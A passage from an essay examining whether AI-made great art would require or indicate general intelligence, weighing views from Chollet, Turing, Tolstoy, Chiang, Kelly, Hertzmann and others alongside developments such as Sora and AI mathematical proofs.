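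For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and skill is the result. He thinks developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program is no more intelligent than "the ink and paper" on which someone writes down a proof. With enough examples, a program that looks up the nearest match in a huge table of situations and correct responses could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else. OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It played with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

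This also answers the complaint that sceptics change the test for intelligence whenever a machine passes it. On Chollet's account, the earlier tests were wrong from the start, because no single skill shows that a machine is intelligent, except the ability to learn a wide range of new skills.

Language models owe much of their literary skill to data. A person who reads two novels a week for fifty years will read about 5,000. A trillion tokens of text is several million novels' worth. By Chollet's standard, a great sonnet from a model trained on that much text is weak evidence of intelligence. A better test would be to invent a poetic form, show the model five examples and see whether it can write a fine sixth.

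One can accept Chollet's warning without accepting his definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, welcomes the idea of efficient learning but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Most people would call a person intelligent who learned slowly but ended up with deep knowledge of every subject and the judgment to use it.

### A worked example

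Bayes' rule is the easiest way to see how a narrow route to great art affects the claim that such art is evidence of general intelligence. The rule multiplies the odds that a machine is general by a likelihood ratio. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain machine is general, or odds of 1 to 9. The machine then originates a great symphony.

Suppose first that half of all general machines would do this, and that only 1% of lesser machines would. The likelihood ratio is 50. Now suppose that engineers know a narrow method of composing, and that 25% of lesser machines would succeed with it. The ratio falls to 2. The new odds in the two cases are

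$$\frac{1}{9}\times 50\approx 5.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{9}\times 2\approx 0.22$$

Odds of 5.6 to 1 are a probability of about 85%, and odds of 0.22 to 1 are about 18%. The same symphony nearly settles the question in the first case but barely changes the probability in the second.

Even a suspicion that a narrow method exists lowers the probability that the machine is general. If the same person thinks there is a 20% chance that such a method exists, the chance that a lesser machine would succeed is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 1%, or 5.8%. The ratio is then about 8.6, and the probability that the machine is general is about 49%. Deep Blue is a good reason to suspect that narrow methods exist for tasks that seem to need a whole mind. Hofstadter's 1979 prediction gave narrow programs no chance of beating everyone at chess, which made the ratio infinite.

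A narrow method weakens the evidence for general intelligence only if it can produce the same achievement. EMI can write short, convincing imitations of Chopin by narrow means, so another such imitation is almost no evidence of general intelligence. But EMI is not known to be capable of a great symphony in a new style, so such a symphony could still be strong evidence.

### Imitation, and the help that EMI had

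Defenders of the necessity claim reply that imitating a style is not originating one. EMI's mazurkas imitate the recognisable style Chopin developed from a Polish dance and the piano music of his day, so they do not contradict another prediction Hofstadter made in 1979, that composing programs would produce "no new kinds of beauty" for a long time.

Cope answered that composers do the same thing. According to ArtsJournal's *Artificial Music Intelligence (It's Here)*, he believed that all music is "essentially inspired plagiarism", in which a composer's brain recombines what it has absorbed. Cope (1999) also complained, in *Facing the Music*, that listeners redefine their terms so that they never have to judge what they hear.

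That is a fair complaint against someone who loved a mazurka until they learned who wrote it and then decided it wasn't music. But it doesn't answer a critic who grants that the piece is beautiful and asks where the beauty came from. Cope is right that recombination doesn't disqualify a composer, just as Turing was right that learning from others doesn't. What matters is how much the composer adds, which one could measure by giving a program only the music Chopin knew before he wrote his first mazurkas. A program that cut up and reassembled that music would probably produce more of what Chopin had heard, rather than what he went on to write.

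Under this reply, *originating* great art still takes general intelligence, but listening to a work is not enough to tell whether its style is original. To judge that, the teachers at Eastman would also have needed to know that Chopin came before the program.

EMI also depended on Cope. Hofstadter thought Cope had put far more work into it than most AI researchers put into any project. Chollet's point about the engineer applies here, since much of the intelligence behind the mazurkas was Cope's understanding of how music fits together. His selection of the program's output probably mattered too. *David Cope and Emily* (2010) describes how he worked with a later program, Emily Howell, which drew on 36 composers from Palestrina to Cope himself. He would give it a phrase, the program would continue it, and he would accept or reject the result, in "a process of carrots and sticks". If he chose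 among EMI's pieces in a similar way before anyone heard them, his taste partly determined what audiences heard.

So EMI does not show that a narrow program can originate great music by itself, and it does not refute the claim that great art requires general intelligence. But it weakens the claim that great art from a machine is evidence of the machine's general intelligence. If a narrow program with a gifted person's help can make music that fools a conservatory, then fine music from a machine may reflect the person's general intelligence instead of the machine's.

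### Models that are not narrow

The third reply is that the best current systems, unlike Deep Blue and EMI, can do many kinds of work. The language models that write stories also write software and prove theorems, so a great novel by one of them could not be explained as a trick found by a program that only writes fiction.

Chollet's 2019 paper described the neural networks of the time as close to his lookup table, able to handle only cases similar to those in their training data. That description is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the test the paper proposed. Whether that makes such models general depends partly on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based only on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Chollet's approach has the opposite risk,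 because a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only skill at those puzzles.

Critics can accept that a model has broad abilities and still deny that this breadth explains its art. The fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues supports this view. Expert readers came to favor the model's writing after it was trained on one author's books, but that training presumably didn't make it better at chemistry or law. A broad system's artistic skill can therefore improve a great deal without any gain in its general ability.

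But the fine-tuning worked because the model had already learned English, and a good deal about people, from an enormous range of text. If the researchers had trained a new network on only one novelist's complete works, it would have produced near gibberish.

A direct test would be to train a model on only one kind of material and see how good its art could become. Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, argues that creativity can emerge in models restricted in this way and should be judged relative to their limited domain. Chutaux first trained an image generator only on pictures, and its output stayed close to them. A second generator, which also drew on literary texts from the same period, produced more varied forms. Even a little breadth might help, but Chutaux also changed the type of network, which may explain the difference, and greater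 variety is far from enough to make art great.

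## The view that art needs experience rather than intelligence

Some writers think an artist must have felt something, lived among other people or wanted to tell them something. Training a program on more kinds of material would make it broader, but in their view no amount of breadth would make it an artist. If they are right, a machine could have the full range of human intellectual abilities and still be unable to make art.

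This view can be a prediction or a definition. The prediction is that a writer who has never felt grief will write about it badly, and that good readers will notice. A great elegy by a machine without feelings would refute it. The definition is that even a perfect elegy is not art unless somebody felt something or meant something by it, so the quality of a machine's elegy and the results of blind tests have no bearing on it.

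### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's examination

Jefferson was professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing also worked, when he gave his lecture on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew it had done so. He thought a machine could easily signal pleasure or grief without feeling either.

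The sonnet adds little to this condition. Anyone who could establish that emotions had caused a machine to write a sonnet would already know that the machine had emotions. Without that proof, even the finest sonnet would not satisfy Jefferson. He also didn't claim that a sonnet written without feeling would be bad.

When *The Times* asked Turing for a comment, he said he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets (quoted in Bernardo Gonçalves, *Can machines think?*). He added that the comparison was a little unfair, because a machine's sonnet "will be better appreciated by another machine". Jefferson still remembered the joke in 1960, when he wrote a postscript to his lecture *The mind of mechanical man*.

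Turing replied at more length in his 1950 paper. He argued that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can know only one's own mind. People avoid it through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to accept the kind of oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote.

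Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would. The machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine doubts that he is serious, since "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. The examination combines two passages from Jefferson's lecture, the demand for a sonnet and the discussion of Descartes's idea that conversation would distinguish people from machines. According to Gonçalves, both passages have pencil marks beside them in Turing's own copy, which survives.

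A machine that gave such answers would understand metre, the associations of words and when someone is teasing, but it wouldn't need to have felt cold. Turing admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness but didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering whether machines can think. That was reasonable for his question, but it leaves Jefferson's point about feeling unanswered.

Rejecting solipsism also doesn't oblige anyone to extend the polite convention to machines. People have good reasons to think that other people feel things, because other people have similar bodies and brains, and babies cry before anyone has taught them a word for pain. *Can machines think*, an early article in the journal *Philosophy*, attributes to John Locke and Descartes the observation that people would be reluctant to credit a talking, arguing parrot with conscious thought. But Locke offers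 weak support for this, because he wrote that people would call such a bird "a very intelligent rational parrot".

Artefacts of Writing (2023), a website, put Turing's questions to ChatGPT in April 2023. ChatGPT defended the line sensibly, saying that spring suggests growth, summer maturity and winter bleakness. But it recognised the line as Shakespeare's instead of answering as the poet, and it did not mention scansion. Asked about Mr Pickwick, it said it could not have personal experiences or emotions.

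That denial is poor evidence, as a claim to have feelings would be. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) points out that a language model's reports of its inner states could easily result from training to give the expected responses. An oral examination can therefore show how well a program understands a sonnet, but not whether it felt anything while writing one.

### Feelings the artist has lived through

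The best-known theory that art depends on feeling is Leo Tolstoy's, in *What Is Art?* (1897). He held that artists use words, sounds or shapes to pass on feelings they have lived through, so that other people feel them too. His example is a boy who has met a wolf and tells the story so well that his listeners share his fear. The boy may have invented the wolf, as long as he has felt that fear himself. Tolstoy considered sincerity an artist's most important quality, and his theory led him to reject Beethoven's Ninth Symphony and nearly all of his own fiction.

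In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued that an artist begins with a confused agitation and finds out what it is by making the work, as a poet does by writing a poem. He considered it craft to choose an emotion in advance and then use reliable methods to produce it in an audience. On this account, training a language model on people's ratings resembles craft more than art, because the developers choose the effect, which is the raters' approval, and adjust the model to produce it.

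Both theories assume that what matters in art is a feeling the artist really had. The strongest objection is that audiences respond to the work, which often doesn't match the artist's feelings. In 1802, Beethoven finished his largely cheerful Second Symphony and wrote in despair to his brothers that his deafness had brought him close to suicide. Listeners can hear that the symphony is cheerful without knowing about the letter, and reading it doesn't make the music sound less cheerful. Critics who judge works apart from their makers will likewise say that a machine's elegy can be sad even if the machine has never felt sadness.

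The theories work better as a prediction about quality. The Common Reader's *Why can't AI write a great novel* recalls Goethe's complaint that even a colour-blind person could understand Newton's theory of colour. It compares language models to that theory because the models can reason about the world but can't see, hear, touch, smell or taste it. Great literature relies on sensory experience. When Keats describes a hare that "limped trembling through the frozen grass", readers need some sense of frozen grass to understand the line.

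That is true of readers, but writers often write from second-hand knowledge. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895), and many readers took him for a veteran. A defender of the theory can reply that Crane had at least felt fear and cold, whereas a language model has only been trained on descriptions of them.

Experiments can test whether reading is enough, but the results so far don't clearly favour either side. The trained readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues narrowly preferred a fine-tuned model's prose to that of human imitators, so a lack of experience did not spoil those passages. But the passages were short, and the researchers supplied the content. The Mila story's strained image of a Thursday that "tastes of almost Friday" might be a result of the program never having tasted anything, but people write images like that too.

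### Choices and communication

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang calls art the result of making a lot of choices. Writing a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices, while typing a 100-word prompt takes about 100. The program must make the rest. It can average the choices that other writers have made, which gives bland prose, or copy the choices of one writer, which gives a derivative story. Chiang denies that big choices, such as the premise of a thriller, matter more than small ones. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if every sentence were replaced with another that meant the same.

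This explains well why most prompters deserve little credit, and it allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller used DALL-E 2 to generate more than 100,000 images, repeatedly revising them, and exhibited 20. Chiang thinks that a person with fine enough control over an image generator could be an artist.

The argument from choices is weaker against the program itself. A program that writes 10,000 words also settles on each one, and training can move it far from the average of what people have written. Chiang could reply that settling on a word isn't choosing it, but that reply depends on his other premise, that art is communication.

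Chiang argues that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. A dog can communicate that it is happy without any words. Chiang compares the program's sentences to the spots on a butterfly's wings that birds mistake for a predator's eyes. He also has a good answer to people who defend language models by saying that most human speech is unoriginal. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry", but a sincere apology still means something. Similarly, a novel can resemble earlier novels and still be new, because it comes from one person's life and reaches a reader at a particular moment.

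If so, people read novels partly as they read letters, and care who wrote them. Nolan (2024), in *AI will never understand what makes writing great*, doesn't doubt that AI will one day write a "good" novel, but asks why anyone would want to read it. Caring who wrote a book is a reason to prefer books by people, but it doesn't show that a machine's book would be worse.

The premise also fits poorly with works whose authors never wanted them read. Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, including *The Castle*. Chiang could answer that Kafka still meant every sentence. But then art would require a mind that means its words, rather than one that is trying to reach an audience, and the theory would be much like Collingwood's.

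Chiang argues separately that current programs aren't very intelligent. Rats learned to drive small plastic vehicles in 24 short sessions, while AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. In 2024 he thought nobody could write a program that learned even a simple task in 24 trials without prior information about it. That view is hard to maintain now that GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at games it had to work out without instructions. Chiang's argument about communication doesn't depend on the one about intelligence, and he accepts that programs may one day do anything a person can.

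### A place among people

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly argues that machines lack the necessary relation to a human community. He begins with a concert in Vienna on 31 March 1913 that ended in a riot. Its conductor, Arnold Schoenberg, is now among the most influential composers of the twentieth century. Kelly concludes that an idea isn't creative unless some community eventually accepts it as good, though that may take years.

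Kelly thinks that a program able to change its own rules could easily produce music as strange as Schoenberg's was in 1913, and he doesn't require composers to respond to their times consciously. But he thinks listeners must be able to hear the music as a vision of how the world should be, and that it would be a mistake to hear a machine's music that way. In his view, people who know that a work came from "some arbitrary act or algorithmic formalism" can't accept it as an expression of a vision for human good. He compares the machine to a monkey that accidentally types *Othello*.

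The comparison with the monkey treats accidents and algorithms as if they were the same, but a program that composes well again and again isn't succeeding by luck. The remaining complaint is that the process is mechanical. Turing predicted this reaction, noting that whenever someone describes how a machine could do something, people find the method "really rather base". Kelly answers that a human mind is more than a brain following algorithms. Even if that is true, he still has to explain why only such a mind could make music that expresses a vision.

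Kelly does not deny that a machine could write music that ranks with the best in its form, and he allows that one might write music in Bach's style that some experts prefer to Bach's own. But he denies that a machine could change the standards by which people judge music. Most great composers didn't do that on Schoenberg's scale either, so a machine could fail Kelly's test and still equal Brahms. He treats mathematics similarly. In 2019 he imagined an AI that solved an extremely important open problem, and said that people might consider it a creative mathematician, but not one comparable to those who changed how mathematicians reason. AI has since helped prove some famous conjectures, so the case is no longer just hypothetical.

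Kelly also says that his claim is "not absolute", because people's norms could change until they attribute creativity to machines. He believes they would do so only by thinking less of themselves. Moruzzi suggests instead that people might refuse to call even a very capable AI creative.

Hertzmann defines art as an interaction between social agents, meaning beings that people consider worthy of empathy and ethical concern. He argues that people don't credit software with authorship for the same reason they don't give gifts to their coffeemakers or marry their cars. He draws on a theory, going back to Darwin, that art evolved because it served social functions by helping people attract mates, show status, strengthen groups and share information. However, he thinks his argument works without the evolutionary history.

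The theory explains some judgements that quality can't explain. A child's drawing is art even if only the family cares about it, and the Grand Canyon is not art, although it is far more impressive. Trainers have taught chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins to paint, but a handler usually decides when a picture is finished and which ones to show, and the animals take no interest in them afterwards. People who argue about whether these paintings are art look for signs that the animal was expressing or appreciating something, not for skill. Hertzmann suspects that people who ask whether a computer's work is good enough to make the computer an artist are also looking for signs of a conscious, feeling being.

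He tests the theory with an imaginary Intent Machine. It picks a news story and an attitude towards it, pays online workers to turn the idea into pictures, has other workers choose the best ones, and writes an artist's statement. Although the machine supplies the intentions, which some people consider the artist's main job, he expects most people to call its builder the artist.

The main difficulty is whether a machine has to be a social agent or only seem like one. Hertzmann writes that an AI might only need people to perceive it as one, and imagines a doll that paints pictures to show its owner affection. But he also says it would be unethical to call such shallow software an artist, because people would wrongly believe it had feelings. If seeming is enough, a chatbot that its users treat as a friend may already qualify, regardless of the quality of its poems. Otherwise, the theory needs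 a way to tell which machines deserve empathy, and so depends on whether they have experience. Either way, the theory determines who counts as an author, and a work without an author could still equal the best in its form.

### The giant gourd

In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* (2026), the philosopher Davide Andrea Zappulli argues that a machine lacks a living body. The argument comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist text that took shape in China before 221 BCE. In the text, the king of Wei gives a man called Huizi a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. Huizi tries to use it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He splits it to make a ladle, which is too big to dip into anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

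Zappulli argues that real creativity starts in perception and belongs only to living things. On his reading, the *Zhuangzi* describes reality as having a structure that doesn't depend on human purposes, but also as a "big clump" that people can divide up in different ways, just as several people may see different things in the same inkblot without any of them being wrong. Creativity, on this view, is the ability to see things in a new way when the old ways fail. Huizi needs this ability when he has tried every use for a gourd that his society taught him and is stuck. Zappulli contrasts this view with Boden's account, on which people combine ideas they already have, and says that language models do the same with tokens.

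The contrast is too sharp. Boden also describes transformation, or changing the rules, and Zhuangzi's boat could be an example. It also does not matter much that a language model combines existing tokens, because human writers combine existing words and the ideas can still be new.

The step from perception to life also needs more support. A robot with cameras and hands perceives gourds in some sense, and could try lifting them. Zappulli could say that only a living thing has needs, so only a living thing can find one way of seeing a gourd better than another. That plausibly explains where human creativity came from, but it doesn't establish that a system without needs can't find new uses for things. Psychologists already test programs on this task. In the study by Domanti and colleagues, GPT-4o's unusual uses for everyday objects were about as original as the average student's.

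### Whether creativity requires consciousness

All these positions raise the question of consciousness, which *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) defines as lived experience, as opposed to the ability to solve problems or converse coherently. In *There's no such thing as AI art*, Matravers sets out how an argument from consciousness would go. If creativity requires consciousness, and AI lacks consciousness, then AI isn't creative, and if art requires creativity, AI can't produce art.

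Philosophers dispute the first premise most. Pearson and colleagues divide them into deniers and accommodators of machine creativity. Deniers say that creativity requires a particular mental process, most often conscious intention, though they have also proposed imagination, emotion, understanding and curiosity. They call what programs do "pseudo-creativity" and say that people call it creative because they overlook the missing process or tend to see minds in machines. Accommodators such as Peter Langland-Hassan and Tom McClelland accept that current AI has no conscious intentions but still call it creative.

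Pearson and colleagues object that the deniers' definitions of "creative" don't fit how people use the word, since even experts call trees and evolution creative. That is a fair point about the word, but a denier can give up the word and still say that people value *Middlemarch* for something other than what evolution does.

Matravers imagines asking an AI for an Agatha Christie novel, a Vivaldi concerto and a Titian painting, and having fairly expert judges rank them among the real ones. He expects the AI's works to do no better or worse. But he thinks that art also connects people with another mind, one that has something at stake in each decision, and that an AI has nothing at stake. His version of the view is therefore a definition, so no improvement in the machines could refute it, but it also predicts nothing about what they will produce.

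A machine might come to have experiences, as some deniers and Hertzmann allow. Hertzmann says that an AI with human-level intelligence and consciousness could make art by definition. In practice, though, nobody could be sure when a machine had begun to have experiences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that many researchers see a lack of agreed, testable indicators of consciousness. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* suggests using less direct evidence than a machine's own reports, as people do with animals that can't speak.

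### If art does need experience

If great art requires experience, and a machine can have general intelligence without it, then the sufficiency claim is false, because some AGIs would be unable to make great art however much they knew. The argument needs both premises. Hofstadter thought that emotions would arise from the way a whole mind is organised. If he was right, every AGI with a mind organised that way would have emotions, and the view that art needs experience would not threaten the sufficiency claim.

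A machine's failure at art would also be little evidence about its intelligence. Goethe's colour-blind reader of Newton lacks an experience, but may understand the theory better than most people. Turing seems to have accepted this. Elsewhere in his 1950 paper, someone asks an imaginary machine for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and it answers, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." He offered this as a good answer for a machine trying to pass as human.

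Success is more complicated. Suppose, to begin with, that a machine with experience is equally likely to make great art whether or not it is general, and that a machine without experience never makes any. Write $E$ for "this machine has experience". The likelihood ratio that measures how strongly great art supports general AI is then

$$\frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid \text{not } G)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

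The art would be evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that experience is more common among general machines than among lesser ones. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is general, and that 10% of general machines and 5% of lesser ones have experience. Because experience is twice as common among general machines, a masterpiece raises the chance that the machine is general from 50% to about 67%, and the chance that it has experience from 7.5% to 100%.

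Those assumptions are too simple, because great art must require more than experience. Dogs have experiences, such as being happy to see someone, but they don't write novels. If a great novel requires both experience and general intelligence, then a machine that wrote one would need both, and the necessity claim would also be true. The arguments from experience don't rule this out, since they add a requirement without showing that the intellectual ones are unnecessary.

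Even then, the novel would mainly be evidence about whether the machine has experiences. People can test a machine's breadth by giving it many different tasks, but they have no comparable test for whether it feels anything. The novel could serve as evidence only if the view is a prediction that a machine without experience would write noticeably worse. If the view is a definition, as for Matravers, critics would have to know that the machine was conscious before they could call its novel art, so they could not use the novel to find out.

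Evidence of experience would also raise a moral question that evidence of intelligence alone might not. Kelly says that if a machine ever matched Einstein's kind of creativity, people would have to grant it the same dignity and moral worth as a human being. But Hertzmann fears that people might call a program an artist and then give it sympathy it doesn't deserve, because it has no feelings.

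## Whether work on art leads toward general AI

The contribution claim, that research on making machines artistic could help to bring about general AI, could be true even if the machines felt nothing and every poem they produced were bad. Some people believe it because they think creativity is a part of intelligence, so building it would mean building part of an AGI. Others think art is good training. A program that learns to make convincing films, for example, may have to learn how the physical world behaves.

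### Creativity in the 1955 proposal

The idea that creativity is part of intelligence is as old as the term "artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) lists seven aspects of the problem, including language, networks of artificial neurons and self-improvement. The last is "Randomness and Creativity". The proposal conjectures that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking because it includes some randomness, which intuition has to guide. It calls this conjecture "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete".

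This fairly describes how a language model writes, with learned probabilities in place of intuition. But guided randomness has not been enough to make models imaginative. Models from different companies still tend to produce the same few metaphors. The proposal also never mentions art. Its examples of creative thinking are the educated guess and the hunch, which mathematicians need as much as poets do.

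In 2014 the computer scientist Dan Ventura made a case closer to the contribution claim. According to Moruzzi, he argued that creativity could give AI systems the robustness they need to become more general. Many programs fail in situations their makers did not foresee. A creative program could find another approach, as Huizi needed to do with the giant gourd.

That is a good reason to want creative programs, but it does not single out art. A delivery robot whose usual street is flooded needs to find another route, which doesn't require making art. Researchers in Ventura's field were building programs that painted, wrote poems and cooked, and today's broad models owe little to those programs. The models' breadth came mostly from general training on text. That text included many novels and poems, so art did contribute something, but people wrote those works, and they did not come from research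 on making machines artistic.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI once gave a much more specific reason to think an art generator could lead to general AI. In February 2024, its *Sora* introduced a program that turned written descriptions into videos up to a minute long. The company called the program a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world, and it expected that ability to be "an important milestone for achieving AGI".

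OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) concludes that making video models larger is a promising way to build simulators of the physical world. OpenAI compressed its training videos and cut them into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. It then trained its model, Sora, on the patches by diffusion, the method most image generators use, in which a network learns to remove noise added to the data. To do this well, the network has to predict such things as how a face looks when the camera moves round it. OpenAI gave it no rules about three-dimensional space or about objects that still exist when something hides them. Yet with enough training, Sora usually kept people and objects consistent when they went out of view. It could show a painter's strokes staying on the canvas, and if a prompt mentioned the video game *Minecraft*, it could imitate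 the game and control the player.

OpenAI admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong, and that someone in a video might bite a cookie and leave it whole. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) reported progress. In older models, a missed basketball shot might jump into the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 the ball bounced off the backboard. But a video only has to look right. Viewers won't notice if a ball lands ten centimetres from where physics would put it, but a robot relying on that prediction to catch the ball could miss.

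OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social app for sharing videos, which it described as some fun on the road to general-purpose simulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would shut Sora down, and by 26 April it was no longer available. Disney's agreement to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for AI video collapsed before any money changed hands. The research team kept working on simulation, now for robotics.

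*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's researchers had begun the year assuming that models like Sora were the best basis for robotics. They had since learned that their general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be applied to robots directly, so OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its general teams. In this case, general AI helped with the specialized task of running robots instead of the other way round.

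This is one company's experience, and OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs. Dropping one route shows that another looked quicker or cheaper, but the first might still have led to general AI. OpenAI may not have finished with Sora, since The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes a plan to bring it back.

Even if Sora had succeeded as a simulator, it would be weak support for the claim that work on art contributes to general AI. The argument was that predicting video would bring general AI closer, which has little to do with the artistic quality customers wanted. A network could learn as much about falling objects from security cameras as from films, and a beautifully composed shot is no more useful for learning physics than an ugly one.

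### Invention without end

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a broader argument for creativity in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). By superhuman intelligence they mean a system that can do a wide range of tasks better than any human, which is more than an AGI has to do. They argue that because people build up knowledge and technology by inventing things without a fixed end point, a system that surpassed people at nearly everything would have to do the same. They doubt that training on ever more existing data would be enough to produce this ability. Like Deutsch, whom they cite, they think the system would have to create, refute and refine explanations.

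Their definition of *open-ended* involves an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over chance. The series is *novel* if there is always an item further on that is harder to predict:

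$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the series always makes a later item easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its series is both novel and learnable. In the simplest case, the observer's error in predicting painting $T$ after seeing $t$ paintings is just $T-t$. After ten paintings, the error is 1 for the eleventh and 10 for the twentieth, so later paintings are always harder to predict. After fifteen paintings, the error for the twentieth has fallen to 5, so the observer has learned something. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned that it is static, nothing new ever comes. Switching at random between unrelated channels fails too, because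 earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

The history of painting roughly fits this definition. A Cubist picture would have baffled almost anyone in 1860, but by 1910 someone who had followed Cézanne could see where it came from. EMI doesn't fit, because a listener who had heard enough of its mazurkas would know what to expect from the rest.

Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended because, during training, it kept finding new ways to play that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But it could only play Go. Another program, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations, but its novelty levelled off after about a month of training. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues thought that large language models were general but not open-ended.

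If they are right, a superhuman AI must be able to invent, but it needn't learn this by making art. Science and engineering are open-ended too, and inventors there can use experiments to find out whether an idea works much more quickly than in art. The definition also doesn't measure quality. A program that produced an endless series of learnable but dull styles would satisfy it, provided the observer was trying to predict style.

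Art could still help a little. Hughes and colleagues point out that a program searching for new things has trouble finding ones people care about, and that language models can guide the search because they have learned from human data what people find interesting. Stories, songs and films are presumably some of the best data on this.

### Art as publicity

Critics of AI art suspect that it helps AI's reputation more than AI research. *AI Art and Its Limitations*, a master's thesis (Sieg, 2023), uses Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised* at the Museum of Modern Art in New York as its main example. A program trained on the museum's digital archive filled a large display with constantly shifting patterns. The art critic Ben Davis called it an "extremely intelligent lava lamp", and another critic, Jerry Saltz, called it a "glorified lava lamp".

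Anadol describes the work as dreaming or hallucinating. Sieg objects that such words suggest a sentient machine, when the program has learned only what the museum's pictures look like, not why they mattered. Sieg sees the same infatuation with technology in the promises people have made about general AI since the 1950s. The thesis also reports Joanna Zylinska's criticism of "platform art", in which technology companies provide tools, residencies and exhibitions, and artists become ambassadors for the companies' brands.

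Altman's post of the Mila story fits this pattern, since it advertised a new model. Two days later, Axios' *AI's creative block* (2025) suggested that creativity could be the last hurdle to AI proving itself humanity's peer. The critics worry about this inference because a story that impresses people makes larger promises about AI easier to believe.

Some of Sieg's argument is out of date. The thesis was about an older kind of image generator, and its doubts about whether chatbots could handle sarcasm and idiom no longer apply to the best models. A spectacle can also use important technology. Publicity can even help bring about general AI by attracting money for research, as the Disney deal would have done. But a popular shopping app could bring in money too, so this is only a trivial sense in which work on art contributes to general AI.

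The critics have a stronger case for doubting the companies' claims. OpenAI had a commercial reason to present Sora as a step toward AGI whether or not it was one, so its announcement alone is little evidence that it was.

### Mathematics and literature in 2026

If creativity were a single ability, a machine that became much more creative in one field should also improve in the others. In 2026 AI made far more progress in mathematics than in literature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The article classes most of AI's mathematical advances as either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove or new applications of known techniques. In August Claude had attempted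 the Riemann hypothesis but not proved it. In November Alpöge and Claude proved it in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day.

Literature has nothing comparable. The Common Reader called the AI writing it had seen "dross or highly derivative", though sometimes entertaining, and thought it implausible that AI would reach the level of Charles Dickens or Emily Dickinson. This is one reader's impression, but the blind tests and the prizes don't show that AI writing has reached that level.

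The comparison is a little unfair to literature. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, so nobody needed the machine to choose the problem. There is no similar agreement about which novels are worth writing. Judging a novel also takes much longer than checking a proof, so a machine could already have written a great one without anyone recognising it. Still, Emerson recognised Whitman's talent within weeks, and several good critics would probably have noticed a machine's masterpiece by now if one were in circulation.

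### Why a proof is easier to learn from than a novel

The leading explanation for the gap concerns training. *Why AI runs away in verifiable domains* attributes most of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each success. For proofs, it works like this:

1. The model writes an attempted proof in a language such as Lean.
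2. A checking program accepts or rejects it, quickly and at almost no cost.
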